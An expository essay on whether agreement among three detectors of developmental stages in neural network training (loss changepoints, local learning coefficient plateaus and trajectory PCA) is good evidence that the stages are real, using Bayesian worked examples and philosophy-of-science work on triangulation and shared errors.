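# Does agreement between training-dynamics detectors show that developmental stages are real?

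## Training stages, three ways of detecting them, and the argument from agreement

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are, and the training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run can take millions of steps. Researchers who study how networks learn often divide a run into developmental stages, a term borrowed from biology. A stage is a period of training during which one kind of change dominates, and a boundary is the step at which one stage ends and the next begins.

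Such stages may be properties of the network or artifacts of the analyst's tools. The case that they belong to the network rests partly on agreement between methods that compute quite different quantities but put a boundary at about the same step. The question matters in practice because if a capability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on an unfinished model offer limited assurance about the finished one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks.

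### One model, learning in order

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with about 3 million weights, on a subset of the Pile, a large text collection. The model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

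The model first learned which pairs of tokens are common. By about step 900, its predictions were within 0.3 nats (the unit of the loss) of perfectly matching the pair frequencies in the data. It then learned common phrases of three and four tokens, which required it to start using word order. After that, it learned to copy earlier patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" once and some lines later has "Marta" again. Pair frequencies don't help predict such a rare surname, but a model can predict it by finding what followed "Marta" the first time. Two kinds of attention head, the components that a model uses to look back at earlier tokens, do this together. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads use the result to find what followed the earlier occurrence. Hoogland's team saw the previous-token heads begin to form in one stage and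 the induction heads in the next.

To follow such a history, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen steps. They also repeat runs with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and, usually, the order of the data. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), five runs with the same training setup gave nearly identical loss curves. A pattern that recurs across runs is not an accident of one run, but it could still come from something all the runs share, such as the data, the schedule of step sizes or the analyst's software.

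### Three detectors

A detector is any procedure that turns a series of checkpoints into a list of proposed boundaries. The simplest kind takes one number per step, the loss, and looks for a loss changepoint, which is a step where the level or slope of the loss curve changes according to a stated statistical criterion.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, give a clean example. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, the loss of a language model falls along one nearly straight line and then, rather abruptly, along a much shallower one. They fit this shape with a power law that has a single break:

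L(t) − a = b · t^(−c₀) · (1 + (t/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L(t) is the loss at step t, a is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and b sets the overall height. c₀ is the downward slope of the first segment, c₁ is the change of slope at the break, and f₁ controls how gradual the bend is. The output is d₁, the step at which the break occurs. The break came at step 5,900 for a model with 14 million weights and at step 4,600 for one with 472 million.

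A formula with one break built in will produce one break for almost any curve, so the evidence for a boundary has to come from how much better the formula fits than an unbroken curve. The break's location also depends on more than what the model is learning. The break for one large model, OLMo-7B, came later than the trend across model sizes would suggest, and Mircea and colleagues attribute this to the model's longer warmup, the opening period in which the training algorithm gradually raises the step size.

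Other changepoint methods scan a signal in order and raise an alarm once its departures from normal pass a threshold. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests three standard ones on the training signals of image-type encoders whose quality sometimes declined during training. Even the best pairings of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs with no decline.

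The second detector uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a set of weights. The landscape is degenerate at a minimum if there are many ways to move the weights without raising the loss much. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) make this exact using V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ in the simplest case (in general there is also a logarithmic factor), and the exponent λ is the LLC.

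With two weights, the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, so halving the tolerance removes only about 16 per cent of the volume. A low LLC therefore means high degeneracy and, in a loose sense, a simpler model. Making the bowl steeper does not change its LLC.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. The estimator of Lau and colleagues samples nearby weights instead:

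estimated LLC = n · β · (average loss at sampled nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes noisy downhill steps while a penalty pulls it back towards where it began. If the landscape is degenerate, the sampler easily finds other weights with low loss, so the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is small. With a million examples, n·β is about 72,000, so a rise of 0.001 in the average loss gives an estimate of about 72.

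Hoogland and colleagues take stage boundaries from the plateaus of the LLC curve over training. They smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the step, and mark the places where the slope is zero or falls below a set tolerance. They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between the step and its logarithm, and the tolerance. In a companion experiment on a small network that learns linear regression, relaxing the tolerance produced several more candidate boundaries.

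The reason for looking at plateaus comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. An ideal Bayesian learner weighs accuracy against complexity by favouring the region of weights with the smallest value of n·(loss) + λ·log n, where n is the number of training examples and λ measures complexity. As n grows, accuracy counts for more, and the learner can shift quite suddenly from a simple region to a more accurate and more complex one. A plateau would then be the period between two shifts. But ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, which a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same study, reports stable estimates throughout training as long as the pull towards the checkpoint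 is strong enough. This eases the worry about noise but doesn't establish what the estimates mean away from a minimum.

Trajectory PCA, the third detector, tracks the network's outputs rather than its weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the few directions along which data varies most. The analyst runs every checkpoint on the same inputs and stacks each checkpoint's outputs into one long vector, a(t). The vectors from T checkpoints form the columns of a matrix A. The principal components are the leading eigenvectors of AAᵀ, and projecting each a(t) onto them gives a smoothed curve of the training run in a few dimensions. In the language model, three components accounted for 56, 15 and 7 per cent of the variation.

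The detector then identifies two kinds of turning point. At a cusp, the first and second derivatives of the curve are both zero, and the path can reverse sharply. At a vertex, the path behaves for a while as if it were circling a fixed point. To find vertices, the analyst draws the best-fitting circle at each step and looks for places where many neighbouring steps have almost the same circle. A turn in a single two-dimensional projection may come from the angle of view, so in the first version of the study the detector reports only the steps at which a form occurs. A form is a single point in the space of outputs that, at one step, accounts for a cusp or a vertex in every two-dimensional projection.

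### The argument

In that first version, plateaus in the LLC located the boundaries and forms served to corroborate them. A form near the end of a stage counted as "further evidence for the correctness of the boundary". (The later version divides training by the LLC alone.) The inference is a case of triangulation, the move from agreement between different methods to the reality of what they detect. Spelled out, it runs:

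1. Detectors that compute different quantities put a boundary at about the same step.
2. If a real boundary lies at that step, the detectors are likely to agree on it.
3. If no real boundary lies there, the detectors are unlikely to agree. **(This is the premise in dispute.)**
4. So the agreement is strong evidence that a real boundary lies there.

Premise 2 has some support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a toy problem in which a network learns the shortest path across a grid. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, stays flat for long periods and then drops quickly, so the stages are easy to see. The LLC estimate rises rapidly at those drops. Premise 2 has exceptions, though, since many of the stages that Hoogland's team found using the LLC were not visible in the loss.

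The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If the detectors agree nine times in ten when a boundary is real and one time in ten when it is not, agreement multiplies the odds that the boundary is real by nine. If they agree six times in ten even when it is not real, agreement multiplies the odds by only one and a half. Premises 1 and 2 do not establish which of these two false-agreement rates is closer to the truth. Nor does the detectors' use of different formulas, because two formulas can respond to the same disturbance.

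*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) is a recent example of this reasoning. Two measures of how the model's internal states evolve both jump between steps 256 and 512 of the training of Pythia-1.4B, a public language model, and the paper takes the jump as the border between two phases of training. The analysis uses 19 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for the entire run, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step, so it can show only that both jumps fall between the same two checkpoints. Wider gaps between checkpoints make such agreement more likely by chance.

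### What "real" can mean

The conclusion also has an ambiguous word in it. Someone who says that a stage is real may be making any of three claims.

The measurement claim is that the curve's shape is not an artefact of the measurement method. Barez and colleagues review a dispute over this. If a test gives credit only for a perfectly correct answer, the score can jump while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly. Some reported jumps disappear under a different metric, but others also appear in continuous metrics. For an LLC plateau, the corresponding check is whether it persists under other sampler, smoothing and tolerance settings.

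The change claim, that something in the network changed at that step, does not follow from a robust curve. Hoogland's team looked for changes in behaviour and structure during each of the language model's five stages. They found no significant changes in the last stage, although the LLC had marked it off like the others, but they may have looked for the wrong things. Conversely, *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a multi-head attention model whose accuracy improves smoothly while its circuits change abruptly.

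The reorganisation claim, which is stronger again, holds that the change is a discrete reorganisation rather than a gradual process divided at an arbitrary point. The heads that later made up the copying circuit in Hoogland's model had begun to work together near the start of the phrase-learning stage, well before their attention patterns showed it. Something certainly changed when the induction heads appeared, but a boundary there would fall partway through a process that had already begun. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp transition arises only from their sum.

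Of these cases, the one in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* comes closest to a true reorganisation. A small transformer trained on sequences from random Markov chains starts with uniform predictions, then counts single tokens in the context, and then switches rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs of tokens. The single-token solution is a different way of doing the task, and there is evidence that it delays the correct one.

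Stages are harder to identify in large language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops over a short interval, and settles on a lower plateau. These drops are spread over the whole run, becoming less frequent as training goes on, and the token losses add up to the familiar smooth curve. If this is right, abrupt changes happen throughout training, and a stage boundary placed at any one step of the total curve is somewhat arbitrary. A boundary would be less arbitrary if many of the drops happened close together, with few just before or after. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a way to look for such shared events, which splits each example's loss into the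 parts due to movement along particular directions in the weights, then groups examples whose losses change together.

Repeating a run with new seeds does not show whether a model reorganised or changed gradually. Wang and colleagues found that the same token drops at about the same time in independent runs, which suggests that the cause is the data rather than random noise. But a gradual process that keeps the same pace in every run would recur just as reliably as a reorganisation.

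Premise 3 is therefore not equally plausible for all three claims. It is easiest to accept for the measurement claim, since a quirk in the LLC sampler has no obvious way to bend the path of the network's outputs at the same step. It is much more doubtful for the reorganisation claim, because a gradual process that speeds up and then slows down could bend the loss curve, flatten the LLC and turn the path of the outputs within the same few checkpoints, without any discrete change.

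## How much agreement is worth when errors are shared

How much such a gradual process weakens the argument from agreement depends on how often it occurs and on whether the detectors' other mistakes also tend to coincide. Even a modest tendency to coincide weakens the argument more than one might expect.

### Where the argument comes from

In the nineteenth century the philosopher William Whewell called this inference the consilience of inductions. One of his examples was Thomas Young's calculation of the wavelength of light from the fringes of shadows, which gave nearly the same figure as his calculation from the colours of thin plates. Whewell took this as confirmation that light is a wave. The standard modern example is Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin had roughly a dozen methods of estimating Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance), and they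 all gave similar values. *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements* (Helgeson, 2013) discusses both examples.

*Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) uses "triangulation" in the narrower sense that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave it in 1959, which is using several methods to measure or detect the same property. Each method has its own possible errors, and if every method gives the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on those errors. The biologist Richard Levins made a similar claim about simplified mathematical models in the 1960s, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

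In 1981, William Wimsatt grouped these practices under the name "robustness". He warned that they all need at least partly independent methods, and that researchers who assume independence on weak evidence may end up with "illusory robustness". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) traces much of the later debate to this need for independence.

Different methods can agree because they share an error, as happened with the mesosome, a new structure that cell biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. One of them, Fitz-James, reported seeing it after several different treatments for preserving the cells, under both electron and light microscopes, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Most scientists now regard mesosomes as an artefact. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains that although the microscopes were different,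 the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

But a shared weak point doesn't make the conclusion false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA can transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six analyses used material purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed a protein content of up to 5 per cent. Their objection to the evidence was fair, even though DNA did turn out to be the transforming substance.

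### Correlated detectors can be independent

Bayes' theorem turns the argument from agreement into one line:

odds of a boundary after the reports = odds before × P(reports | boundary) / P(reports | no boundary)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the probability of getting these reports if there is a boundary.

Two detectors that track real boundaries will have correlated outputs even if their errors are independent, so correlated outputs don't show that the detectors are dependent. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability of a boundary, and each detector reports one with probability 0.8 if it is there and 0.2 if it isn't. Each detector then reports a boundary half the time overall. If their errors are independent, the chance that one reports a boundary rises to 68 per cent when the other has. Stegenga and Menon borrow an example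 from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. A newspaper and a radio station that cover the same baseball game will mostly give the same score, but they can still be independent sources about the game.

What matters is the dependence that remains among cases with a boundary, and among cases without one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote down the relevant conditions in an account of common causes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out. Let S be a real boundary, and let A and B be the reports of two detectors:

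P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) · P(B | S)

P(A and B | no S) = P(A | no S) · P(B | no S)

P(A | S) > P(A | no S)

P(B | S) > P(B | no S)

The two inequalities mean that each detector responds to boundaries. The two equations mean that A and B are conditionally independent given S, or, as philosophers put it, that S "screens off" A from B.

Elliott Sober in 1989, and later Fitelson in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, analysed independent evidence in these terms. Two pieces of evidence are independent with respect to a hypothesis if the support each gives it doesn't depend on whether one already has the other. Screening off guarantees this. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so three detectors with a ratio of 4 each have a joint ratio of 64.

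Overall correlation is evidence of something weaker. Helgeson argues that agreement is first of all evidence that several procedures respond to the same thing. In Helgeson's example, two spring scales each give 20 readings, with random errors of variance 1. Their averages should typically differ by about 0.3 if both scales measure the same quantity, and by about 7 if they measure separate quantities, each with a prior variance of 25. A near-exact match is therefore about 22 times as probable if there is only one quantity.

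This is a good argument against artefacts that affect one instrument, such as dust on one microscope's lens. But an artefact that affects every instrument is also a single common cause. It would make the detectors agree, as a real boundary would, so we can't tell from their agreement which of the two is responsible.

Even inferring a common cause from a correlation is risky when the quantities change over time. In Sober's well-known counterexample to Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain correlate because both rise steadily, although neither affects the other and nothing drives both. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with both of the usual defenses of the principle against this counterexample. Training curves also drift in one direction for long periods.

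### Three reports that are worth less than one

Suppose the prior odds are even and each of three detectors has the same rates as before, reporting a boundary with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't. One report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a boundary to 80 per cent. If the errors are independent, all three detectors report a boundary with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 when there is one and 0.2³ = 0.008 when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 64, which raises the probability of a boundary to 98.5 per cent.

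Now suppose that in 15 per cent of the cases without a boundary, a shared artefact sets off all three detectors. Each detector keeps its false-alarm rate of 0.2, so somebody who tested them one at a time would notice no difference. To keep that rate, each detector must give false alarms in about 5.9 per cent of the remaining cases (0.05 divided by 0.85), and there the false alarms are independent. So:

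P(all three report | no boundary) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.1502

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.512 / 0.1502, or about 3.4, and the probability of a boundary is only 77 per cent, compared with 80 per cent from one detector alone.

This happens because going from one report to three lowers the probability of detecting a real boundary by a larger proportion than the probability of a false report. Since the detectors miss boundaries independently, all three catch a real one with probability 0.512, compared with 0.8 for a single detector. If there is no boundary, the probability of a false report drops only from 0.2 to 0.15, because three quarters of each detector's false alarms now come from the artefact, which also sets off the other two.

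Taking the reports in order, the first gives a ratio of 4, and the second raises it only to 4.2. By then, if there is no boundary, the artefact is almost certainly present, and the third detector will also report a boundary with probability 0.98. If there is a boundary, that probability is 0.8, so the third report is mild evidence against a boundary.

If the detectors share an artefact, two reports and one silence are stronger evidence than three reports. The ratio is about 46, because the silence rules the artefact out, compared with 4 if the errors are independent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the artefact always triggers every detector. Stegenga (2009) complains in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that evidence from several methods usually conflicts, and that scientists have no systematic way of combining it when it does. There is a systematic way in this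 example, but the answer changes by a factor of more than ten depending on how the errors are related, which researchers seldom know.

The 15 per cent is only an illustration. With the same detectors and other rates for the artefact, three reports are worth the following:

| Share of no-boundary cases in which the artefact sets off all three | Likelihood ratio of three reports | Probability of a boundary |
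|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 30 | 97% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 91% |
| 15% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 72% |

An artefact that sets off every detector in 1 per cent of the no-boundary cases halves the ratio. When that share reaches about 13 per cent, three agreeing reports are worth less than one. Adding more detectors of the same sort can't make up for this, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, where *s* is the share. At 5 per cent, even a hundred agreeing detectors could not raise the ratio above 20.

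The example assumes that the detectors miss real boundaries independently. If they caught and missed them together, all three would report 80 per cent of the time when a boundary was real, and the ratio with the 15 per cent artefact would be 5.3 rather than 3.4. Independent misses seem more realistic here. Hoogland and colleagues saw stages in the LLC that they did not see in the loss, and if those stages are real, one detector missed boundaries that another caught.

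### Repeating a measurement or varying it

It seems obvious that two different methods should be worth more than the same method used twice. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that this isn't always so. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives a simplified version of their model. A source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one ignores the facts and gives a positive report with probability a. Two sources are independent if the reliability of one has no bearing on the reliability of the other. The likelihood ratios of two positive reports are:

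two independent sources: [(r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r))]²

one source used twice: (r + a²(1 − r)) / (a²(1 − r))

Two matching reports from the same source confirm more than matching reports from two different sources whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, for example, the ratio is 3.8 for the same source and 2.4 for different sources. An unreliable source that answers at random would probably have contradicted itself, so two matching answers suggest that the source is reliable.

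Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. Computing the same correlation twice from the same data gives the same number, whether or not it means anything. Claveau therefore gives the unreliable source a fixed bias towards one answer, so a second report from it adds nothing. With the same r and a, one report has a ratio of about 1.6, and so do two from the same source, while two independent sources still give 2.4. In this version, fully independent reports always give more support than fully dependent ones.

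Each model fits part of what happens with the LLC. Its estimator samples nearby weights at random, so rerunning it with new random numbers tests whether a plateau is sampling noise. But if the estimate is off because the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the loss, every rerun will be off for the same reason.

Trying other settings helps more than a plain rerun, but it has a similar limit, which Houkes and colleagues describe for simulations of how neighbourhoods segregate. A result may hold however far the simulated residents can see, but that is evidence about real cities only if there is reason to think that the correct model is among those tried. Similarly, a plateau that appears under every choice of smoothing and tolerance may still depend on something that none of those choices changed.

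Claveau then lets independence vary by degree. Greater independence usually strengthens confirmation, with exceptions only when the prior trust in each source is below about 18 per cent. In some of those exceptions, a second agreeing report lowers the probability of the hypothesis, because it suggests that both sources are biased in the same direction.

The third report in the worked example has the same effect, though its detectors are much more reliable. In Claveau's terms, a detector with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 is reliable 60 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to give a positive or negative result. For detectors with these rates, misses are as strongly correlated as false alarms in Claveau's model, whereas only false alarms are correlated in the worked example. The 18 per cent threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that another agreeing detector will help.

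### Methods that differ but are not independent

When people call two methods independent, they often mean that the methods work differently. Ian Hacking argued that we can trust microscopes because different kinds rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the methods use different materials, assumptions or theories. The first premise of the triangulation argument, that the detectors compute different quantities, is a claim of ontic independence.

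Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder case to show that ontic independence isn't enough to make two agreeing clues stronger than one. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. Two tests that have nothing in common correctly identify a blond hair and type A blood left by the murderer. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent have blond hair and 60 per cent have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40 per cent, so each clue alone favours La Jolla with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have *both* features, against 40 per cent of the others. Together the clues have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from a half to a third.

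Such reversals can't happen if each piece of evidence supports the hypothesis by itself and the two pieces are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Stegenga and Menon prove that the pair then gives more support than either piece alone. They admit that their counterexamples are contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common. They also point out that the increase in support may be small and that scientists often can't know whether the conditions hold.

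Kuorikoski and Marchionni are more optimistic. They argue that, to find out whether a phenomenon exists, researchers need only ask whether the processes that produced the data share systematic errors or biases. If they don't, the results are independent of each other conditional on the phenomenon. There is no general test for shared errors, but scientists don't need one because they can investigate particular instruments and errors. Independence also comes in degrees, so agreement between partly independent methods still has some value.

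On this account, two methods can be independent for one question and not for another. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare two kinds of brain imaging, fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and MEG, which tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but as evidence about what the area is for, both depend on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located. Likewise, the LLC and the path of the outputs can be independent evidence for the measurement claim even if they are not independent evidence for the reorganisation claim.

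Tuning can also destroy two methods' independence. Stegenga, following the philosopher William Bechtel, notes that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, after which agreement between the two is to be expected. An analyst does the same by adjusting the tolerance on the LLC slope until the stage boundaries line up with bends in the loss.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni rule out using the same agreement twice, first to conclude that the detectors are reliable and then, because they are reliable, to become more confident in the boundary. They add that if a result and the methods behind it are doubtful for similar reasons, agreement gives no legitimate reason to accept the result.

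### The many ways of having no stage

Independence when the hypothesis is false is probably the condition that fails most often. The hypothesis that there is a boundary at this step is fairly specific, but its negation covers everything else that could have happened in training, and some of those things are much more likely than others to set off a detector.

Suppose that a quarter of the cases without a boundary are speed-ups, in which a gradual process quickens for a while and then slows down. The other three quarters are featureless drift. Each detector reports a boundary in 65 per cent of the speed-ups and 5 per cent of the drifts, which again comes to an overall false-alarm rate of 0.2. Suppose also that the detectors share no data or computation, and that within each kind of case their errors are completely independent. The probability that all three report is then:

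0.25 × 0.65³ + 0.75 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.069

If the errors were independent across all the cases without a boundary, the probability of three false alarms would be 0.008. The likelihood ratio of three reports would then be 64, and the probability of a boundary would be 98.5 per cent. Because the errors are not independent, the ratio is about 7.4 and the probability is 88 per cent. This happens without any artefact or malfunctioning detector, because one false alarm makes it more likely that the case is a speed-up, which makes the other false alarms more likely. Errors are correlated in this way whenever the alternatives to a boundary differ in how readily they set off more than one detector.

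*Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (2013) makes the general point that screening off may fail when the stated cause leaves out part of what produces the effects. This applies to detectors because their output depends only partly on whether a boundary is present.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach makes this point against probabilistic accounts of independence in general, and prefers to judge a new method by which rival explanations it can rule out. One example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Seeing it in several types of pollen is not independent evidence that moving molecules cause it, because a vital force in all pollen, or some quirk of the liquid, would produce the same result each time.

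Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that the problem is less severe than it looks. When researchers infer a phenomenon from data, the alternatives they must rule out do not include every logically possible way for it to be absent. The results need to be independent only with respect to plausible causes that could mimic the phenomenon. For instance, all experiments depend on scientists having oxygen to breathe, but this does not count as a shared error.

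That is a reasonable reply for many laboratory instruments, whose likely faults are specific to each device. It helps much less with training stages, because a speed-up is one of the most plausible causes on the list and produces a boundary-like signal in all three detectors. To reveal the problem, one would have to know how often the detectors report a boundary together in runs without one, because their separate false-alarm rates would not show it. That joint rate depends on how common speed-ups are in those runs.

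How much agreement is worth also depends on what "boundary" means. Suppose the network starts changing faster without reorganising, and this sets off all three detectors. Their reports are a joint false alarm if a boundary is meant to be a reorganisation. If the claim is only that something in the network changed faster around that step, the reports are correct, and their agreement is much stronger evidence.

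## What the three detectors have in common by construction

Joint false alarms can come from events in the network, such as speed-ups, or from overlaps in how the detectors work. The overlaps are easier to examine, because anyone can trace a detector to its inputs. The table lists these inputs for a changepoint search on the loss, and for the LLC and trajectory PCA as Hoogland and colleagues used them in the first version of their study.

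| Input | Loss changepoint | LLC plateau | Trajectory PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the checkpoint | Yes | Yes, as the sampler's starting point | Yes |
| Evaluation data | Usually held-out examples | Batches of examples from the same source | A fixed set of inputs |
| Labels (the right answers) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neighbouring weights | No | Yes | No |
| Whole trajectory | Only to smooth or fit the curve | Only to smooth the curve | Yes, to find the components |
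| Smoothing | A fitted formula or a Gaussian process (a flexible smooth curve) | A Gaussian process | A Gaussian kernel (a weighted moving average) |
| Time axis | Step or its logarithm | Logarithm of the step | Spacing of the checkpoints |
| Analyst's thresholds and settings | How large a change counts | Tolerance on the slope; sampler settings | Number of components; which circles count as a vertex |

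All three detectors start from the same saved weights. If a checkpoint falls on a brief spike in the loss, they all analyze the same unusual network, much as the microscopes in the mesosome case examined specimens with the same artifact. A feature of the training recipe, such as the end of warmup, can also affect all three, and at the same step in every run.

The three detectors also use the same list of checkpoints. PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so periods with more checkpoints have more influence on the components. Wide gaps between checkpoints can make a smooth turn in the path look sharp. Olsson and colleagues, who first applied trajectory PCA to transformers, saw what looked like a sharp point. With more checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues found a vertex there instead, where the path turns smoothly.

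Hoogland and colleagues also processed the loss and the LLC the same way, fitting a Gaussian process to each curve and taking its slope against the logarithm of the step. That slope equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number. A slope of zero is therefore zero on either axis, but a fixed tolerance on the logarithmic slope is about 19 times stricter per step at step 17,000 than at step 900. Bends in the loss depend on the axis even more. A loss that falls as a power of the step is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic but a pronounced curve when both are linear.

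Trajectory PCA differs from the other two detectors in the rows for labels and the loss function. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) study transformers that read a sequence of 16 input–output pairs following a hidden linear rule, plus noise, and predict each output from what came before. The researchers ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences and gave PCA the resulting 8,192 predictions from each, without the correct outputs.

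### How the loss enters the LLC estimate

The LLC estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the average loss at nearby weights. This baseline is a point on the loss curve, up to the choice of evaluation data. At a minimum of the loss, this is not a problem, because the difference measures only how much the loss rises nearby. Away from a minimum, some nearby weights have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the difference combines rises and falls in the loss.

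A network with a single weight w shows how. Let its loss be a bowl with its minimum at m and curvature h:

L(w) = L_min + (h/2)(w − m)²

The checkpoint sits at w\*, where the loss exceeds the minimum by D = (h/2)(w\* − m)². The sampler draws weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)(w − w\*)²)

where γ, the localisation strength, sets how hard the penalty pulls the sampler back to the checkpoint. Write a for nβh. The sampled weights then follow a bell curve with variance 1/(a + γ). Its centre lies between the minimum and the checkpoint, at a fraction γ/(a + γ) of the distance from the minimum. The average loss over that bell curve is

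L_min + h/(2(a + γ)) + D·(γ/(a + γ))²

Subtracting the checkpoint's loss, L_min + D, and multiplying by nβ gives

estimated LLC = a/(2(a + γ)) − nβD·[1 − (γ/(a + γ))²]

The first term depends on the curvature and the pull, and it approaches 1/2, the true LLC of any such bowl, as the pull weakens. The second term is the excess loss at the checkpoint minus the part that the pull stops the sampler from removing.

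With a = 9 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.45 at the minimum. If the checkpoint is slightly off the minimum, so that nβD = 0.1, the estimate falls to about 0.35, although the curvature has not changed. It reaches zero when nβD is about 0.45 and is negative beyond that.

A stronger pull shrinks the loss term, but it shrinks the curvature term faster. Raising γ from 1 to 9 lowers the curvature term from 0.45 to 0.25 and the loss term from 0.099 to 0.075, so the loss term grows from 22 to 30 per cent of the curvature term. This proportion keeps rising towards 40 per cent as the pull gets stronger. In this example, a strong pull makes the estimate steadier but does not make it a purer measure of geometry.

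When the pull is much stronger than the curvature in every direction, a similar result holds for any smooth loss and any number of weights:

estimated LLC ≈ (nβ/2γ)·(total curvature) − ((nβ)²/γ)·(length of the gradient)²

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The loss term is then proportional to the steepness of the loss curve, which a loss changepoint detector monitors. Most networks train with algorithms that rescale the gradient and estimate it from small batches, so the connection is usually looser. Still, it can cause both detectors to raise a false alarm together.

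A brief disturbance could do the same. If the loss rises for a few checkpoints and then recovers, the excess loss temporarily lowers the LLC estimate, leaving a dip in the LLC curve. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, so unless the smoothing removes the dip, the plateau search will put a boundary there, at the same step as the bump in the loss.

The one-weight example leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make the problem look worse than it is. In a network with many weights, each direction contributes its own pair of terms. Excess loss along a nearly flat direction adds little to the estimate, because the sampler can't travel far enough to remove it. With γ = 1, the estimate includes only 2 per cent of the excess loss when a = 0.01, but 99 per cent when a = 9. Gradient descent tends to remove excess loss along steep directions first, so much of what remains in the middle of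 training probably lies along nearly flat directions and barely affects the estimate.

The example omits other features that make the real problem harder. A perfect bowl has no degeneracy, which is what the LLC is supposed to measure. Real landscapes also have directions that curve downwards, where the sampler stays near the checkpoint only if the strength of the pull, γ, is larger than nβ times the downward curvature. The example assumes perfect sampling too, but the practical sampler takes a limited number of steps with noisy gradients.

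Noise in the baseline loss also affects the estimate. The algorithm of Lau and colleagues uses the checkpoint's loss on the full dataset as the baseline, but computes the sampled losses on small batches. If those batches are harder than average by 0.01, the estimate rises by 0.01·nβ. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to the batch size divided by its logarithm. For batches of 100, nβ is about 22, so the estimate would rise by about 0.22. With the default setting for a million examples, it would rise by about 720.

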